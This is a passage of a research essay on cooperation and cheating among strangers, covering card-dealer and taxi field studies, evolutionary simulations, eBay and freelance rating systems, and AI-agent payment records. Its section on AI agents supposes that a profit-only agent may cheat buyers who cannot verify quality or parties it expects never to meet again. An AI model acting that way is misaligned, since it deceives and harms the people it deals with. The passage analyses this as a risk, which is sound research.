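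The contestants had also played earlier rounds together, in which they voted on whom to send home, and those whose final opponent had tried to vote them off were less likely to split. They could talk before choosing, and a promise to split strongly predicted that the contestant who made it would split. But contestants were no more likely to split when their opponent seemed likely to, so many of them apparently weren't splitting just because they expected their opponent to.

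### Sellers with less to lose

None of these studies varies the chance of a future encounter while holding the rest of the situation fixed. List's field experiment comes closest. After the laboratory rounds, he sent buyers onto the floor of the card shows, where the dealers didn't know an experiment was under way. Each buyer asked for a particular baseball card and offered either $20 for a copy in very good condition or $65 for a perfect one. Untrained buyers can't judge condition well, so a dealer could easily pass off a worse card. List then had a professional company grade every card.

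He classed dealers as non-local if they attended fewer than three shows a year in the area, didn't plan to attend more, and had neither a shop nor an online business. The table shows how much more a card was worth for each extra dollar the buyer paid.

| Setting | Extra value delivered per extra dollar |
|---|---|
| Abstract laboratory game, one round | $1.10 |
| Same game, described as a card sale | $0.65 |
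| Sale of real cards, face to face in the laboratory | $0.45 |
| Show floor, local dealers | $0.31 |
| Show floor, non-local dealers | No reliable effect |

The drop between the first two rows could be due to chance. The difference between the last two could be because local dealers care about their reputation, or because more considerate people become local dealers. List could separate these explanations because the market for collectable event tickets and ticket stubs changed. Until April 2003, no company graded them and nobody expected one to, and neither local nor non-local dealers gave better tickets for $30 than for $10. After a company announced that it would begin grading, local dealers started to give better tickets to buyers who paid more, while non-local dealers still did not.

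The dealers' promises followed the same pattern. Before the announcement, local dealers who described a ticket's quality delivered less than they had claimed in 82% of cases, and non-local dealers did so in 71%. In card and ticket sales where grading was available or on its way, local dealers kept their word in 47% of cases and non-local dealers in only 9%. In the laboratory sale, no dealer delivered less than claimed.

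This fits the last section's formula for strangers with records. Local dealers always had future business to lose, but that did not restrain them until someone could check what they sold.

A non-local dealer selling an ungraded ticket comes as close as anyone in these studies to passing all four tests. The buyer was unlikely to return, could not tell whether the ticket was good, and so had nothing to report to anyone. Dealers in this position showed little sign of the generosity that List found in the laboratory. But the sample has only 14 claims about quality from non-local dealers in that period, and dealers may not have known how a grader would judge a ticket. The measure is also narrow, because a dealer who gave every customer a decent ticket regardless of price would show no gift exchange.

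In *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (2011), Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues studied a market with almost no regular customers. Athens had about 14,000 licensed taxis. If taxis came along at random, a resident who took 100 rides a year would meet any particular taxi about once in 140 years. Nearly every ride was therefore a one-shot encounter for the driver, whoever the passenger was.

Three men took 174 rides in sets of three, each taking his own taxi from the same stand to the same destination within a minute or two of the others. One gave the destination in Greek, another added in Greek that he didn't know the city, and the third said the same in English. All of them carried hidden satellite trackers, which the researchers used to work out the detour and the correct fare.

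On average, drivers took the apparent residents on routes 3% longer than the shortest of the three rides, and the Greek visitors and the foreigners on routes 8% longer. They overcharged 5% of the apparent residents, 9% of the Greek visitors and 19% of the foreigners, for instance by adding bogus surcharges or using the night rate during the day. In the final version of the study, Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2013) estimated that not knowing the tariff made passengers about fifteen percentage points more likely to be overcharged.

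In a summary of the study, Balafoutas (2013) wrote that "information is the key": drivers cheated each passenger on what that passenger could not check. Balafoutas and colleagues reject the apparent explanation that drivers treated people worse because they were less likely to see them again. A driver who worried about repeat business would have treated Greek visitors better than foreigners on both route and fare. Greek visitors, who didn't know the route, got detours as long as foreigners did. But they knew the national tariff, and drivers overcharged them about as rarely as they overcharged residents.

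A passenger who notices a false charge can argue, shame the driver or report it, and the driver may be fined or lose their licence. Rides with informed passengers therefore fail the fourth test, that nothing outside the encounter takes away the gain from cheating. Rides with foreigners came closer to passing it, and four out of five foreigners were still charged the correct fare for the distance they travelled. Their drivers may have been honest or only cautious, because they could not be sure that an English speaker hadn't looked up the tariff.

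List concludes that concern for others is of secondary importance in real markets. Fehr and Charness (2024), reviewing a much larger literature, find that a large majority of people have some social preferences, meaning they care about what others get as well as their own payoff. These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because a dealer may care about customers but not enough to give up $30 on a card when the customer will never know. People who hand in wallets also see themselves as responding to someone's loss, whereas a dealer may regard a good margin as part of the business.

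### Why mistakes about strangers could favour generosity

Cohn and colleagues suggest that people return lost wallets partly out of concern for the owner. In three countries, employees were about nine percentage points more likely to report a wallet if it contained a key, which is valuable only to the owner. The rest of the motive seems to be reluctance to see oneself as a thief. In surveys, people said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money, but that a key made no difference to this feeling. More money also makes keeping the wallet more tempting, but in this case the discomfort grew faster than the temptation.

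Even if acting on such feelings loses money, Delton and colleagues think the feelings could have evolved through ordinary reciprocity, because people can never be sure that they won't meet someone again. The first section gave one result from their simulations, and the setup of those simulations matters for the objections.

Each generation of the simulation had 500 players, sorted at random into pairs. Some pairs played one round of a prisoner's dilemma, and others played an uncertain number of rounds. Each player received a cue, a number that tended to be higher in pairs that would meet again, although the ranges for the two kinds of pair overlapped. The player used this cue and the true share of repeated pairs to work out which kind of pair it was more likely to be in. It then either defected throughout or played tit for tat, cooperating first and then copying its partner's last move. Players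 reproduced in proportion to their earnings, with occasional mutations, for 10,000 generations.

In Delton and colleagues' model, the probability of cooperating after concluding that an encounter was one-shot could evolve. It started near zero, the value that textbooks recommend. It rose to 96% when repeated pairs averaged ten rounds, and to 87% even when they averaged only five. With clearer cues, so that only 7% of the encounters that seemed one-shot were really repeated, it still reached 47% with ten rounds.

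Cooperating with a likely stranger can earn more on average than defecting. A player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the partner 3. In a pair that meets ten times, two cooperators earn 2 points each per round, or 20 in all, while a player who defects from the start gets 3 points once and then nothing. Mistaking a repeat partner for a stranger therefore loses 17 points, while mistaking a stranger for a repeat partner loses only 1. In the main example, the chance of a repeated pair is 16%, so the expected loss is 0.16 × 17, or about 2.7 points, from defecting and 0.84 × 1, or about 0.8 points, from cooperating. If the partner is ready to cooperate, cooperating earns more on average whenever the chance of a repeated pair is above 1 in 18.

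In a second set of simulations, players always acted on their beliefs, but the amount of evidence they needed before treating an encounter as one-shot could evolve. They evolved to need a lot of evidence, and they cooperated in about 60% of the encounters that really were one-shot and defected in only 1% of those that were repeated. Cooperation also survived when players sometimes defected by accident and their partners never forgave them.

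Zimmermann and Efferson (2017), in *One-Shot Reciprocity Under Error Management Is Unbiased and Fragile*, object that the players who evolve are not irrational or biased, because they behave as someone would who weighed the odds correctly. A player that cooperated whenever the chance of a repeated pair was above 1 in 18 would cooperate in about 66% of one-shot encounters and defect in about 1% of repeated ones, which is very close to what evolved. This makes the result more convincing as economics but weaker as an explanation of experiments, because it accounts for cooperation by people who think they might meet again much better than for cooperation by people who are practically certain that they won't.

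Zimmermann and Efferson also object that the players are too rigid. A player must choose at the outset between tit for tat and permanent defection, and cannot switch when it meets the partner again. A more flexible player could defect in the first round and start cooperating if there is a second. A partner playing tit for tat would punish it once and then return to cooperation. Over ten rounds the flexible player earns 3, loses 1, and then earns 2 in each of the other eight, for a total of 18. That is 2 less than it would earn by cooperating from the start, whereas permanent defection would earn 17 less. With so little to lose, a 16% chance that the pair will meet again no longer justifies cooperating with apparent strangers. Zimmermann and Efferson find that one-shot cooperation does not reliably evolve once players can respond to new information about how long a relationship will last.

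The argument therefore depends largely on whether a first betrayal can be repaired. If partners never forgive, the loss of 17 and the argument both stand. McNally and Tanner had already discussed flexible strategies and forgiveness in a letter within months of the original publication, and Delton and colleagues replied. People forgive some things and not others, so the truth for human evolution probably lies between the two versions of the model, but we can't tell where from simulations alone.

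There is evidence that people adjust their behavior to how long a relationship will last. In *Why humans might help strangers*, Raihani and Bshary (2015) cite experiments in which people cooperate less when an interaction will not be repeated or is about to end, and more when others can see what they give. They use these findings to argue against the older, simpler "mismatch" or "big mistake" hypothesis, which holds that humans evolved in small groups where everybody met again and so have no instinct for dealing with real strangers. The findings are less of a problem for Delton and colleagues' version, because their players do respond to cues but need strong ones before they defect.

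### Competition between groups and other accounts

The main rival explanation is that cooperation evolved through competition between groups. When groups compete, for example in war or in surviving a drought, a group whose members help each other may outlast one whose members don't, even though each helper would do better by holding back. Groups differ far too little genetically for this to work through genes, because people who marry into other groups keep mixing them. Supporters therefore argue that it works through culture. Newcomers adopt the customs of the group they join, which keeps groups distinct, and groups with cooperative customs spread. Over time, people might evolve a tendency to help members of their own group and punish those who don't help, even in anonymous, one-time encounters.

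This account can explain why someone would cooperate when certain of never meeting the other person again, the case where the argument from mistakes is weakest. Cohn and colleagues' data also partly fit it, in that people tended to return more wallets in countries whose values extend moral norms beyond the in-group, although this correlation could have many causes.

Raihani and Bshary list several difficulties with the theory. Some models suggest that a tendency to conform makes helping harder rather than easier to evolve. Communities within one culture differ in cooperativeness about as much as whole cultures do, so apparent cultural differences may come from local conditions. The theory also predicts help only for members of the in-group. A volunteer in an anonymous experiment has no particular reason to think that the other player is a member, and people would normally expect only outsiders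 to be strangers they will never see again.

They also suggest that the standard games leave out two things that make cooperation with strangers worthwhile in ordinary life. Helping strangers can be a way to find good partners, since a stranger who responds well may become a regular one. People can also often divide a large exchange into small steps and stop if the other side fails to respond. Two traders who hand over ten items one at a time turn a single encounter into ten linked ones. Neither is possible in a laboratory prisoner's dilemma where each player makes one choice and leaves.

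These explanations are largely compatible. Someone might return a wallet because keeping it would feel like theft. They might feel that way because of their upbringing, and also belong to a species in which reciprocity made such feelings useful. Present evidence doesn't show how much each factor contributes.

### What carries over to AI agents

The findings about incentives are the easiest to apply to AI agents. A selling agent can also face buyers who cannot judge quality, and if it aims only at profit, it has the same reason to cheat as a dealer whose goods nobody can grade. In List's market, having a permanent business in the area did not improve a dealer's conduct when quality was impossible to verify. A persistent identity will probably do as little for an AI agent's customers if they cannot tell good work from bad. The Athens drivers' behavior suggests that a buying agent also takes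 a risk when its request reveals which prices or terms it doesn't know, because the seller learns where it can safely cheat.

The motives are harder to apply to AI agents. Employees returned wallets partly because they didn't want to think of themselves as thieves, and a taxi driver may dread an angry scene. An AI agent may have no equivalent motives, and it did not evolve living among neighbours. Human rates such as 53% on a game show or 51% for wallets containing money are therefore poor forecasts of what agents will do.

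AI agents may not behave like the selfish player in a textbook. Cohn and colleagues asked 279 leading academic economists to predict how often people in the United States would report a lost wallet. On average, the economists predicted about 69% for an empty wallet and 66% for one containing $94.15, but the actual rate rose with the amount of money. Since experts can misjudge even the direction of an effect on human behavior, predictions about AI agents also need testing.

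Delton and colleagues' argument may apply even to agents without human motives, because it can be restated as a calculation. In the swap between shopping agents from the first section, suppose partners who become regulars trade ten times on average and never forgive a betrayal. An agent that cheats a future regular gets 3 once and 1 in each of nine later rounds, for a total of 12, which is 8 less than the 20 it would get by being honest. Being honest with a partner it will never meet again gets it 1 less than cheating would. An agent should therefore deal honestly with any cooperative newcomer that has at least a one in nine chance of becoming a regular.

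But an AI agent may be much surer than a person that it won't meet the other party again, for example if its principal needs a single item and will then shut it down. The agent may also find it easy to apologise and resume trading, which would weaken the case for honesty as forgiveness did in the simulations. And the calculation requires the share of encounters in the agent's world that lead to another, which Delton and colleagues gave their players at birth.

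## How often online traders meet again, and what ratings add

Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002) measured how often human traders meet again on eBay, the online auction site. In *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions*, they followed 1,000 sellers from February to June 1999. Buyers had to pay before receiving or inspecting anything, knew the sellers only by pseudonyms, and seldom bought from the same seller again. Yet millions of sales took place, and very few buyers complained.

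### Repeat trade on eBay

The 1,000 sellers made 168,680 sales to 121,564 buyers, which gives 138,458 different buyer-seller pairs. Over the five months, 89.0% of these pairs traded only once, and 1.1% traded more than four times.

The share by encounters is lower, since pairs that traded once made about 123,000 of the sales, or 73%. *How Effective Are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms?* (Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels, 2004) cites the 89% as a share of all encounters rather than of pairs. The share by value is unknown, because eBay did not let Resnick and Zeckhauser publish anything that would reveal its revenue, such as average prices.

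Based on the totals, 18% of sales were followed by another sale between the same two parties within the period. The share was 11% after a first sale and about 50% after a second or later sale.

One in nine was also the share of newcomers who had to return for honesty toward them to be worthwhile in the last section, but that calculation assumed that regulars trade ten times. On eBay, pairs that traded more than once averaged three sales. With the payoffs of the shopping agents' swap, cheating a partner who would have traded three times brings a total of 5 instead of 6, a loss of 1, while cheating a one-time partner gains 1. Honesty toward newcomers would then be worthwhile only if at least half of them came back.

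Even 11% probably overstates how often a buyer and seller had a real second meeting. Most repeat sales came within a few days of each other, often because sellers charged less for shipping when a buyer bought several items together. Resnick and Zeckhauser think most of these are best seen as single interactions. A buyer who wins three auctions in a week and waits for one parcel gives the seller only one opportunity to cheat. But the count also misses anyone who came back after June, which pushes the figure down.

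The prospect of selling to the same buyer again was thus too weak to keep eBay's sellers honest. But they sold an average of 169 items each in the five months, so a seller could expect to keep trading on the site even if they rarely dealt with the same buyer twice.

### Freelancers and firms

*Bidding for Reputation* (Cui, 2025) describes most jobs on Freelancer.com, one of the largest freelance platforms, as one-off transactions, but doesn't give a rate. This is despite freelance platforms seeming better suited to repeat dealing, since a client who finds a good programmer has reason to hire that person again. The study covers 83,210 programming jobs posted between June and December 2018. The median winning bid was $61 and the mean was $213, so a minority of large jobs accounted for most of the money. If clients rehire mainly for large jobs, one-shot dealing could make up a much smaller share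 of the money than of the encounters.

Stanton and Thomas (2025), in *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms?*, used records of 170,556 hourly jobs that clients posted between January 2008 and June 2010. They left out repeat hires to study competition between applicants, so their figures don't measure how often clients rehired. Hired workers billed 71 hours on average, and a typical job took 16 hours a week, which suggests a contract of about a month. The client could follow the work through monitoring software, and could presumably end the contract if the first week went badly. Such a contract is closer to a repeated game, because the two sides exchange work and pay in small steps, as Raihani and Bshary's traders do. A count by pairs would still record it as one encounter.

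Platform records also miss pairs who keep trading off the platform. A client and a freelancer who trust each other can avoid the platform's commission by dealing directly, which economists call disintermediation. Gu (2021), in *Technology and Disintermediation in Online Marketplaces*, cites a survey on one large freelance marketplace in which about 90% of transactions involved disintermediation after the platform had matched the two sides. This figure is surprisingly high, and it is hard to check because a platform can't observe the deals it loses.

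In October 2017, China blocked Skype, which people on an American freelance platform used more than any other program to contact each other directly. Gu compared freelancers in mainland China with similar ones in Hong Kong, Macau, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia. Over the next six months, the mainland freelancers' hours per job on the platform rose by about 33%, and their charges per job by about 28%. Their messages to clients also contained fewer signs that the two sides planned to leave the platform. This suggests that many of them had been taking work off the platform before the block.

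Better information about freelancers can encourage clients to hire them outside the platform. *Trust and Disintermediation* describes an experiment in which Gu and Feng Zhu increased trust on a freelance marketplace. According to *A Disquieting Lack of Evidence for Disintermediation in a Home-Cleaning Platform*, by Astashkina, Bray and colleagues, Gu and Zhu showed some clients an extra satisfaction score for each freelancer. They measured disintermediation, the movement of work off the platform, by searching chats for phrases such as "avoid fees". Clients became more likely to hire good freelancers, but when trust was high enough, they also became more likely to take the work elsewhere, which cancelled the platform's gain in revenue. Astashkina and colleagues found little evidence of disintermediation among customers of a home-cleaning platform.

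Where traders often leave a platform to deal with each other directly (disintermediation), the relationships missing from its records are probably the most trusting ones. The records will then overstate how much trade is one-shot, and the error may be largest when trade is measured by value.

Trade between firms can produce an even wider gap between the three counts. Suppose a manufacturer places a $1,000 trial order with each of 20 suppliers, drops 18 of them, and then places 50 more orders with each of the other two, spending another $500,000 on each. One-time dealings make up 90% of its pairs, 15% of its orders and less than 2% of its spending. The shopping agent in the first section's example spent 93% of its money with sellers it used once, because it made its large purchases from them, while the manufacturer makes its large purchases from the suppliers it keeps.

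Long partnerships can also start between strangers. Bolton and colleagues quote the economist John McMillan's account of Vietnam in the 1980s. The law gave firms little protection, but people in the same line of business met every day in teahouses and bars to discuss which customers were reliable. About half of the entrepreneurs in a sample said they had no earlier connection with the businesses that became their long-standing partners.

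### How ratings replace a second meeting

An online rating system spreads the same kind of information among people who never meet. Bolton and colleagues explain why this can be enough by describing a buyer who always forgets how the last purchase went. A seller has no reason to treat this buyer well, even if the two trade every day, unless something reminds the buyer of what the seller did. The seller has the same reason to behave well if that information goes to a different buyer instead.

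By this argument, strangers with perfect records should trade as much as fixed partners do. Bolton and colleagues tested this with 144 students at Penn State University. In each round, a buyer and a seller each started with 35 points. The buyer could keep the points or send them to the seller as the price of an item. If the seller shipped the item, both ended with 50. If the seller shipped nothing, the seller ended with 70 and the buyer with 0. Cheating therefore gained the seller 20 points more than shipping did. Each later sale lost because of it would cost the seller a gain of 15, so losing two sales made cheating unprofitable.

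Each market ran for 30 rounds. In the first market, players met a new counterpart every round and saw no history. In the second, they also changed counterparts every round, but buyers saw all of the seller's past shipping decisions. In the third, the same two players stayed together throughout.

| Market | Share of rounds in which buyers bought | Same, when the seller had no history yet |
|---|---|---|
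| Strangers | 37% | 65% |
| Strangers with feedback | 56% | 77% |
| Fixed partners | 83% | 93% |

Feedback raised the share of possible trades that were completed to 2.8 times its level among strangers without feedback. Fixed partners completed 1.8 times as many trades as the group with feedback. Ratings helped a great deal but did not fully replace meeting the same partner again, even though the feedback in this experiment was automatic and always true.

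Part of the shortfall arises because a buyer who takes a chance on a newcomer produces information that benefits later buyers. In the feedback market, buying from a seller with no history earned the buyer 31 points on average, less than the 35 from not buying. Later buyers could use what the first had learned and earn 40 points by choosing a seller who had shipped the last order. With fixed partners, the same buyer takes the risk and uses the information, and buying from a newcomer earned 40 points.

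Buyers' experience with one seller also affected how they treated others. In the feedback market, a seller who had shipped their last order was 11 percentage points more likely than average to make a sale if the buyer's last purchase had gone well. If another seller had cheated that buyer, the advantage shrank to 2 points. Honest sellers in such a market therefore lose sales when others cheat, and their good conduct also helps their competitors.

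Trade collapsed in the last two rounds of both the feedback and the partners market, when a good record was about to lose its value. This is decent evidence that most of the sellers who shipped earlier were protecting future sales. Some had other reasons, because sellers shipped about 36% of the time even in the strangers market.

### What a good record is worth

The price was fixed in the laboratory, so the results could not show how much buyers will pay for a good record. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) measured this in *The value of reputation on eBay*. One of them, John Swanson, sold vintage postcards on the site through an account with a score above 2,000 and a single negative rating. He opened seven new accounts and prepared 200 pairs of similar lots. He sold one lot of each pair, chosen at random, through his established account and the other through a new one. The service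 was the same, and nobody seems to have noticed the experiment.

The established account sold 63% of its lots and the new ones sold 56%. Buyers were willing to pay the established account 8.1% more, but the 95% confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to almost 20%. Non-experimental studies of eBay, including 15 that Resnick and colleagues review, mostly found that a better record helped sellers but disagreed about how much. In the 1999 data, Resnick and Zeckhauser found that sellers with better records sold more of their items but got no higher price, at least for the two kinds of item they examined.

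In a market where sellers could easily change names, an 8% price advantage alone would be a weak deterrent to fraud. The average starting bid for the postcards was about $13, and 8% of that is roughly a dollar. A seller who took $13, sent nothing and opened a new account would have to sell about a dozen lots at the newcomer's price before the lower prices cancelled out the gain. The new account's lower chance of selling each lot adds to the penalty, but the discount should shrink as the account collects ratings.

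Records seem to be worth more to freelancers. Cui estimates that employers will pay 22 to 24 percentage points more for a worker with five good reviews than for the same worker with no reviews. About half of this premium reflects higher expected quality, and the rest reflects skill the worker gained on the earlier jobs. New workers accept low pay at first and raise their bids after good reviews. Their low starting pay is like the dues that newcomers pay in Friedman and Resnick's model, except that nobody imposes it. In Cui's model, the platform has four times as many matches as it would if workers thought only about the current job.

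*Digitization and the Contract Labor Market* describes an experiment by Amanda Pallais on a freelance platform. She hired workers for ten hours of data entry and gave some of them a public score out of five with a one-sentence comment. Even this short record raised their later employment, especially if they had little experience. Without such a first job, a capable newcomer may find no one willing to take the risk of hiring them, as in the laboratory.

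Cabral and Hortaçsu (2006), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, reconstructed the histories of eBay sellers of coins, laptops or Beanie Babies to see what happens when a seller's record is damaged. They couldn't see past sales directly, so they used the number of ratings a seller received each week as a stand-in. The median seller had 397 positive ratings and one negative. In the published version, Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010) found that a seller's weekly sales growth fell from 5% before the first negative rating to −8% after it.

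Later negative ratings had much less effect on sales, and they arrived 25% faster than the first. One explanation is that sellers work hard to protect a perfect record and make less effort once it is gone. Resnick and Zeckhauser had suggested another, which they call stoning, in which buyers may be more willing to complain about a seller after others have. If the first explanation is right, a system that punishes the first offense heavily and the second hardly at all gives sellers with one bad mark little reason to recover.

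### Inflated and missing ratings

Ratings can influence sellers only if they reflect what happened. In the 1999 data, buyers rated the seller after 51.7% of sales, although they gained nothing by it. Of these ratings, 99.1% were positive, 0.6% were negative and 0.3% were neutral. They must have overstated how satisfactory online trade was. Bolton and colleagues cite a 2002 estimate by the research group GartnerG2 that fraud was 12 times as common in internet transactions as in stores.

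Resnick and Zeckhauser describe a culture of courtesy, in which people thank each other after a good sale and tend to say nothing after a bad one. In one of their examples, 10% of sales turn out badly. Only about 0.3% of all sales received a negative rating, so about 3% of the bad ones would appear in the record. By the formula for strangers with records, a seller with the payoffs of the shopping agents' swap would do better by being honest only if it expected at least 33 later sales, as many eBay sellers did.

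But the formula assumes that every later buyer turns away a seller with a bad mark, and eBay's buyers did not. In a second experiment, Resnick and colleagues compared new postcard accounts that had one or two negative ratings with new accounts that had none. The negative ratings had no detectable effect on what buyers would pay, though with only 35 pairs of lots, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Buyers still had good reason to care about the ratings. In the 1999 data, among sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings, those with one earlier neutral or negative rating received a neutral or negative rating on 2.5% of sales, compared with 0.7% for those with a clean record.

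This seems to conflict with the sharp fall in sales that Cabral and Hortaçsu found. Their typical seller had hundreds of good ratings, though, and they measured sales over time rather than the price of a matched item. Some of the fall could also have come from sellers losing interest after the first complaint.

The effect of ratings also depends on how buyers see them. In 1999, eBay displayed the number of people who had rated a seller positively minus the number who had rated them negatively. A seller with 100 positive and three negative ratings scored 97, which looked almost as good as the 100 of a seller with no negative ratings. Resnick and Zeckhauser estimated that the first seller was about three times as likely to cause a problem on the next sale (0.53% against 0.18%). To find the negative ratings, a buyer had to scroll through all the positive ones. In 2003, eBay began to show the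 percentage of positive ratings next to the score. According to Resnick and colleagues' review, Cabral and Hortaçsu found that the share of negative ratings affected prices only after this change, which suggests that few buyers had used that information before.

Still, a buyer who used a statistical model based on sellers' past ratings and was willing to pass up half of all items could have avoided more than four-fifths of the sales that ended in a reported problem.

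### Retaliation and silence

On eBay, sellers could rate buyers too. When a buyer left a neutral or negative rating, the seller responded with a negative one 19.4% of the time, compared with 1.2% of the time overall. Some of these responses were not retaliation, because a missing parcel can leave both sides angry. But eBay itself said in 2008 that buyers were "more afraid than ever to leave honest, accurate feedback", as quoted in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard* (Klein, Lambertz and Stahl, 2016). Earlier work by Klein and others had found that buyers left more of their negative ratings near the end of the rating period, when sellers were less likely to respond.

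Sellers could also discourage complaints by praising the buyer first. Only 0.07% of buyers left a neutral or negative rating after the seller had praised them, compared with 0.81% when a satisfied seller waited for the buyer to rate first. Resnick and Zeckhauser caution that sellers who give prompt feedback may also communicate better, and so cause fewer problems.

In May 2008, eBay stopped sellers from rating buyers negatively. To test how this affected sellers' conduct, Klein and colleagues followed the average star ratings of a sample of about 15,000 users. Since May 2007, buyers had also been able to give sellers between one and five stars for the accuracy of the description, communication, and the speed and price of shipping. The threat of retaliation had never distorted these ratings, because the site published only averages and a seller couldn't tell who had given a low score.

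Buyers' satisfaction rose significantly after the change, but sellers did not leave the market at a higher rate. Klein and colleagues conclude that the same sellers began behaving better once buyers could complain safely. This is probably the clearest evidence that flaws in a rating system let sellers make less effort, and that better rules can fix part of the problem at little expense. The conclusion assumes that buyers used the stars in the same way before and after the change, and Klein and colleagues find support for this in the data.

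Freelancer.com prevents retaliation differently, by hiding each side's rating until the other has submitted one. Even so, about 80% of the ratings in Cui's sample are five stars out of five. Some of these may reflect good work, and others may reflect courtesy, which a rule about timing can't prevent.

Silence is harder to fix than retaliation. A disappointed buyer can stop using the site without complaining, which leaves the seller with a clean record and costs other sellers a customer. No single seller has much reason to prevent this, since most of the damage falls on others. The students behaved similarly when they bought less from everyone else after one seller cheated them. A rising average score could therefore mean that sellers have improved, or that the buyers who would have complained have left.

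### Fake ratings and last sales

At first, any eBay user could rate any other, so a seller could ask friends for praise. From February 1999 the site accepted negative ratings only from people who had dealt with the seller, and a year later it extended this rule to all ratings. A dishonest user could still get around the rule by trading with an accomplice. Resnick and colleagues did this to prepare their second experiment. They used invented accounts with no ratings to buy lots from three of Swanson's new accounts, then complained that the goods were not as described.

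The researchers damaged their own sellers' records for research, but sellers could use the same method to raise their own ratings or lower a competitor's. They would have to pay the platform's fee and run a second account. A rule that only buyers may rate therefore protects a market best when it is hard to open many accounts.

Buyers can limit the damage from an attack on ratings by relying on their own experience with sellers. In a laboratory market in *How to Disrupt a Market* (2026), each seller had a permanent nickname, and buyers were more likely to buy from a seller they had an established trading relationship with, even after accounting for the seller's public rating. An attack on the ratings did little harm there, and the paper suggests these relationships as one reason. This defense works only for buyers who meet the same sellers again. In a market like eBay's, where nine out of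 ten buyer-seller pairs traded once, most buyers would have had only the public record to rely on.

A genuine record can also mislead if the seller plans to stop using it. Cabral and Hortacsu found that sellers received more negative ratings just before they left eBay than on average over their time on the site, and that sellers with worse records were more likely to leave. Theory predicts this when only the seller knows they will soon leave. It does not prove that the sellers planned to cheat, because a business that is failing for other reasons may also ship late and answer fewer messages, and a seller might leave because of the complaints. In each case, the buyer is relying on ratings from when the seller was still trying to keep customers.

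Resnick and Zeckhauser mention a related trick, in which a seller can deal honestly in cheap goods to build up a score and then cheat on an expensive item. This is easier when ratings count a $5 sale as much as a $500 one, and few buyers will check what a seller's earlier ratings were for.

### Guarantees, payment protection and removal

In the postcard experiment, most of buyers' willingness to buy from sellers with few or no ratings must have come from something other than ratings. Accounts that started with no ratings and ended with at most 17 received, on average, more than 90% of the price that buyers would pay a dealer with 2,000 good ratings.

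Guarantees are unlikely to explain why people bought. Resnick and Zeckhauser note that companies like eBay did not stand behind their sellers in those years. Buyers could use escrow, where a third party holds the payment until the goods arrive, but few did. eBay pursued fraud but imposed no other penalties for a bad record. People may have bought because the sums were small and most sellers were honest. Resnick and Zeckhauser add that a rating system can deter cheats simply because people believe it works, even if they are wrong.

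The freelance platform that Stanton and Thomas studied handled all payments and guaranteed that workers on hourly contracts would be paid for the time they billed, so the risk of not being paid did not depend on the client's reputation. A worker could accept a job from a client with no history and no intention of returning, because the client could not gain by withholding pay. Hourly contracts accounted for more than 80% of workers' earnings, so the guarantee covered most of the money paid on the platform. Measured by value, most of these encounters were therefore not one-shot in the strategic sense on the client's side, no matter how rarely the two parties worked together again.

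Despite the guarantee, workers paid by the hour could still work slowly or badly, so the platform relied on monitoring software and ratings. Fixed-price contracts reversed the risks. The worker was paid only after completing the project successfully, so an unfair client could gain by claiming that good work was bad.

Refunds raise a similar difficulty, because a buyer may reasonably trust a market with good refunds even when its sellers have little incentive to behave well. If a platform repays a cheated buyer from its own funds and lets the seller keep the money, the seller still gains. Taking the money back removes the gain from that sale, but if the platform does this for only half of the sales that go wrong, cheating remains profitable on average and the platform needs a further penalty to deter it.

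Removal from the platform is a penalty of this kind. In terms of the earlier theory, it has the same effect as every future counterpart immediately refusing to deal with the cheat, including those who never look at ratings. The platform must still detect misconduct and recognize a seller who comes back under another name. Even in its early years, eBay asked people registering with a free email address for a credit card, partly to detect when the same card was used again. Resnick and Zeckhauser thought this made returning harder but not impossible.

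The effect of adding such protections is difficult to measure because a platform usually applies them to everybody at once, leaving no unprotected sellers for comparison. Outside inspection is easier to study because some goods have it and others don't. In Resnick and colleagues' review, one study of sports cards found that negative ratings reduced a seller's chance of making a sale unless a professional had graded the card. Another found that comic book buyers paid more attention to the seller's record when they had no professional grade to rely on.

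## What payment and posting records show about agents meeting again

Blockchain payments and posts on Moltbook, a social network built for AI agents, are two large public records of whom agents deal with. How often agents appear to meet again in either record depends heavily on what researchers count as an agent and as an encounter. On a quick reading, agents appear to deal with the same counterparts hundreds of times in the payment records, but almost never on Moltbook.

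### How software pays for a single request

Bank cards don't suit one-cent purchases because card processors typically charge a fixed fee of about 30 cents per payment, according to *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The x402 protocol, named after the web status code for "payment required", lets software pay for each request in digital dollars instead.

Suppose a program asks a server for market data. The server replies with the code 402 and a price. The program signs a permission to transfer that amount of USDC, a digital currency worth one dollar per unit. A company acting as a facilitator submits the permission to a blockchain, a public ledger of transfers, and pays the transaction fee. The server then sends the data.

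x402 launched in May 2025 and handled more than 100 million payments within seven months, according to *A402* (2026). In October 2026, Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, reported that the analytics firm Chainalysis had counted more than 138 million payments on Base, one of the blockchains that x402 uses. The article takes faster spending and the repeated refilling of wallets as signs that developers are making automated purchases part of everyday work.

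These payments are hard to count because nothing on the blockchain marks them as x402. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that the program and server communicate off the blockchain, and that the resulting transfer looks like any other transfer authorised in the same way. A count of all such transfers is therefore an upper bound on the number of x402 payments.

Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, counted only transfers that a known facilitator had submitted. They found 136.7 million such payments on Base, worth $44.1 million in total, in the 280 days from September 2025 to June 2026. The money came from 491,587 wallets (addresses that can hold and send funds) and went to 116,781 wallets.

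### Which payments reached someone else

Investigators of fake trading usually look for identical amounts, perfect regularity or activity around the clock. These signs don't help here, because a real agent buying data at a fixed price shows them too. Ling and colleagues relied instead on the fact that a real purchase must move money to someone outside the buyer's control.

They traced where each busy recipient's payers got their money and where the recipient sent the money it received. They put wallets in the same cluster if one funder had supplied them all and funded hardly any others, or if their addresses shared an unlikely pattern of characters. They did not count an exchange that funds thousands of unrelated wallets as a link.

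They called a payment fictitious if a wallet paid itself, or if the payment took place inside a cluster that no money ever left. They called it internal if the payer and recipient belonged to the same cluster but some money did leave it. They left all other payments unattributed, which went to recipients outside any known cluster containing the payer.

| Kind of payment | Share of payments | Share of value |
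|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Internal to a cluster | 63.8% | 16.8% |
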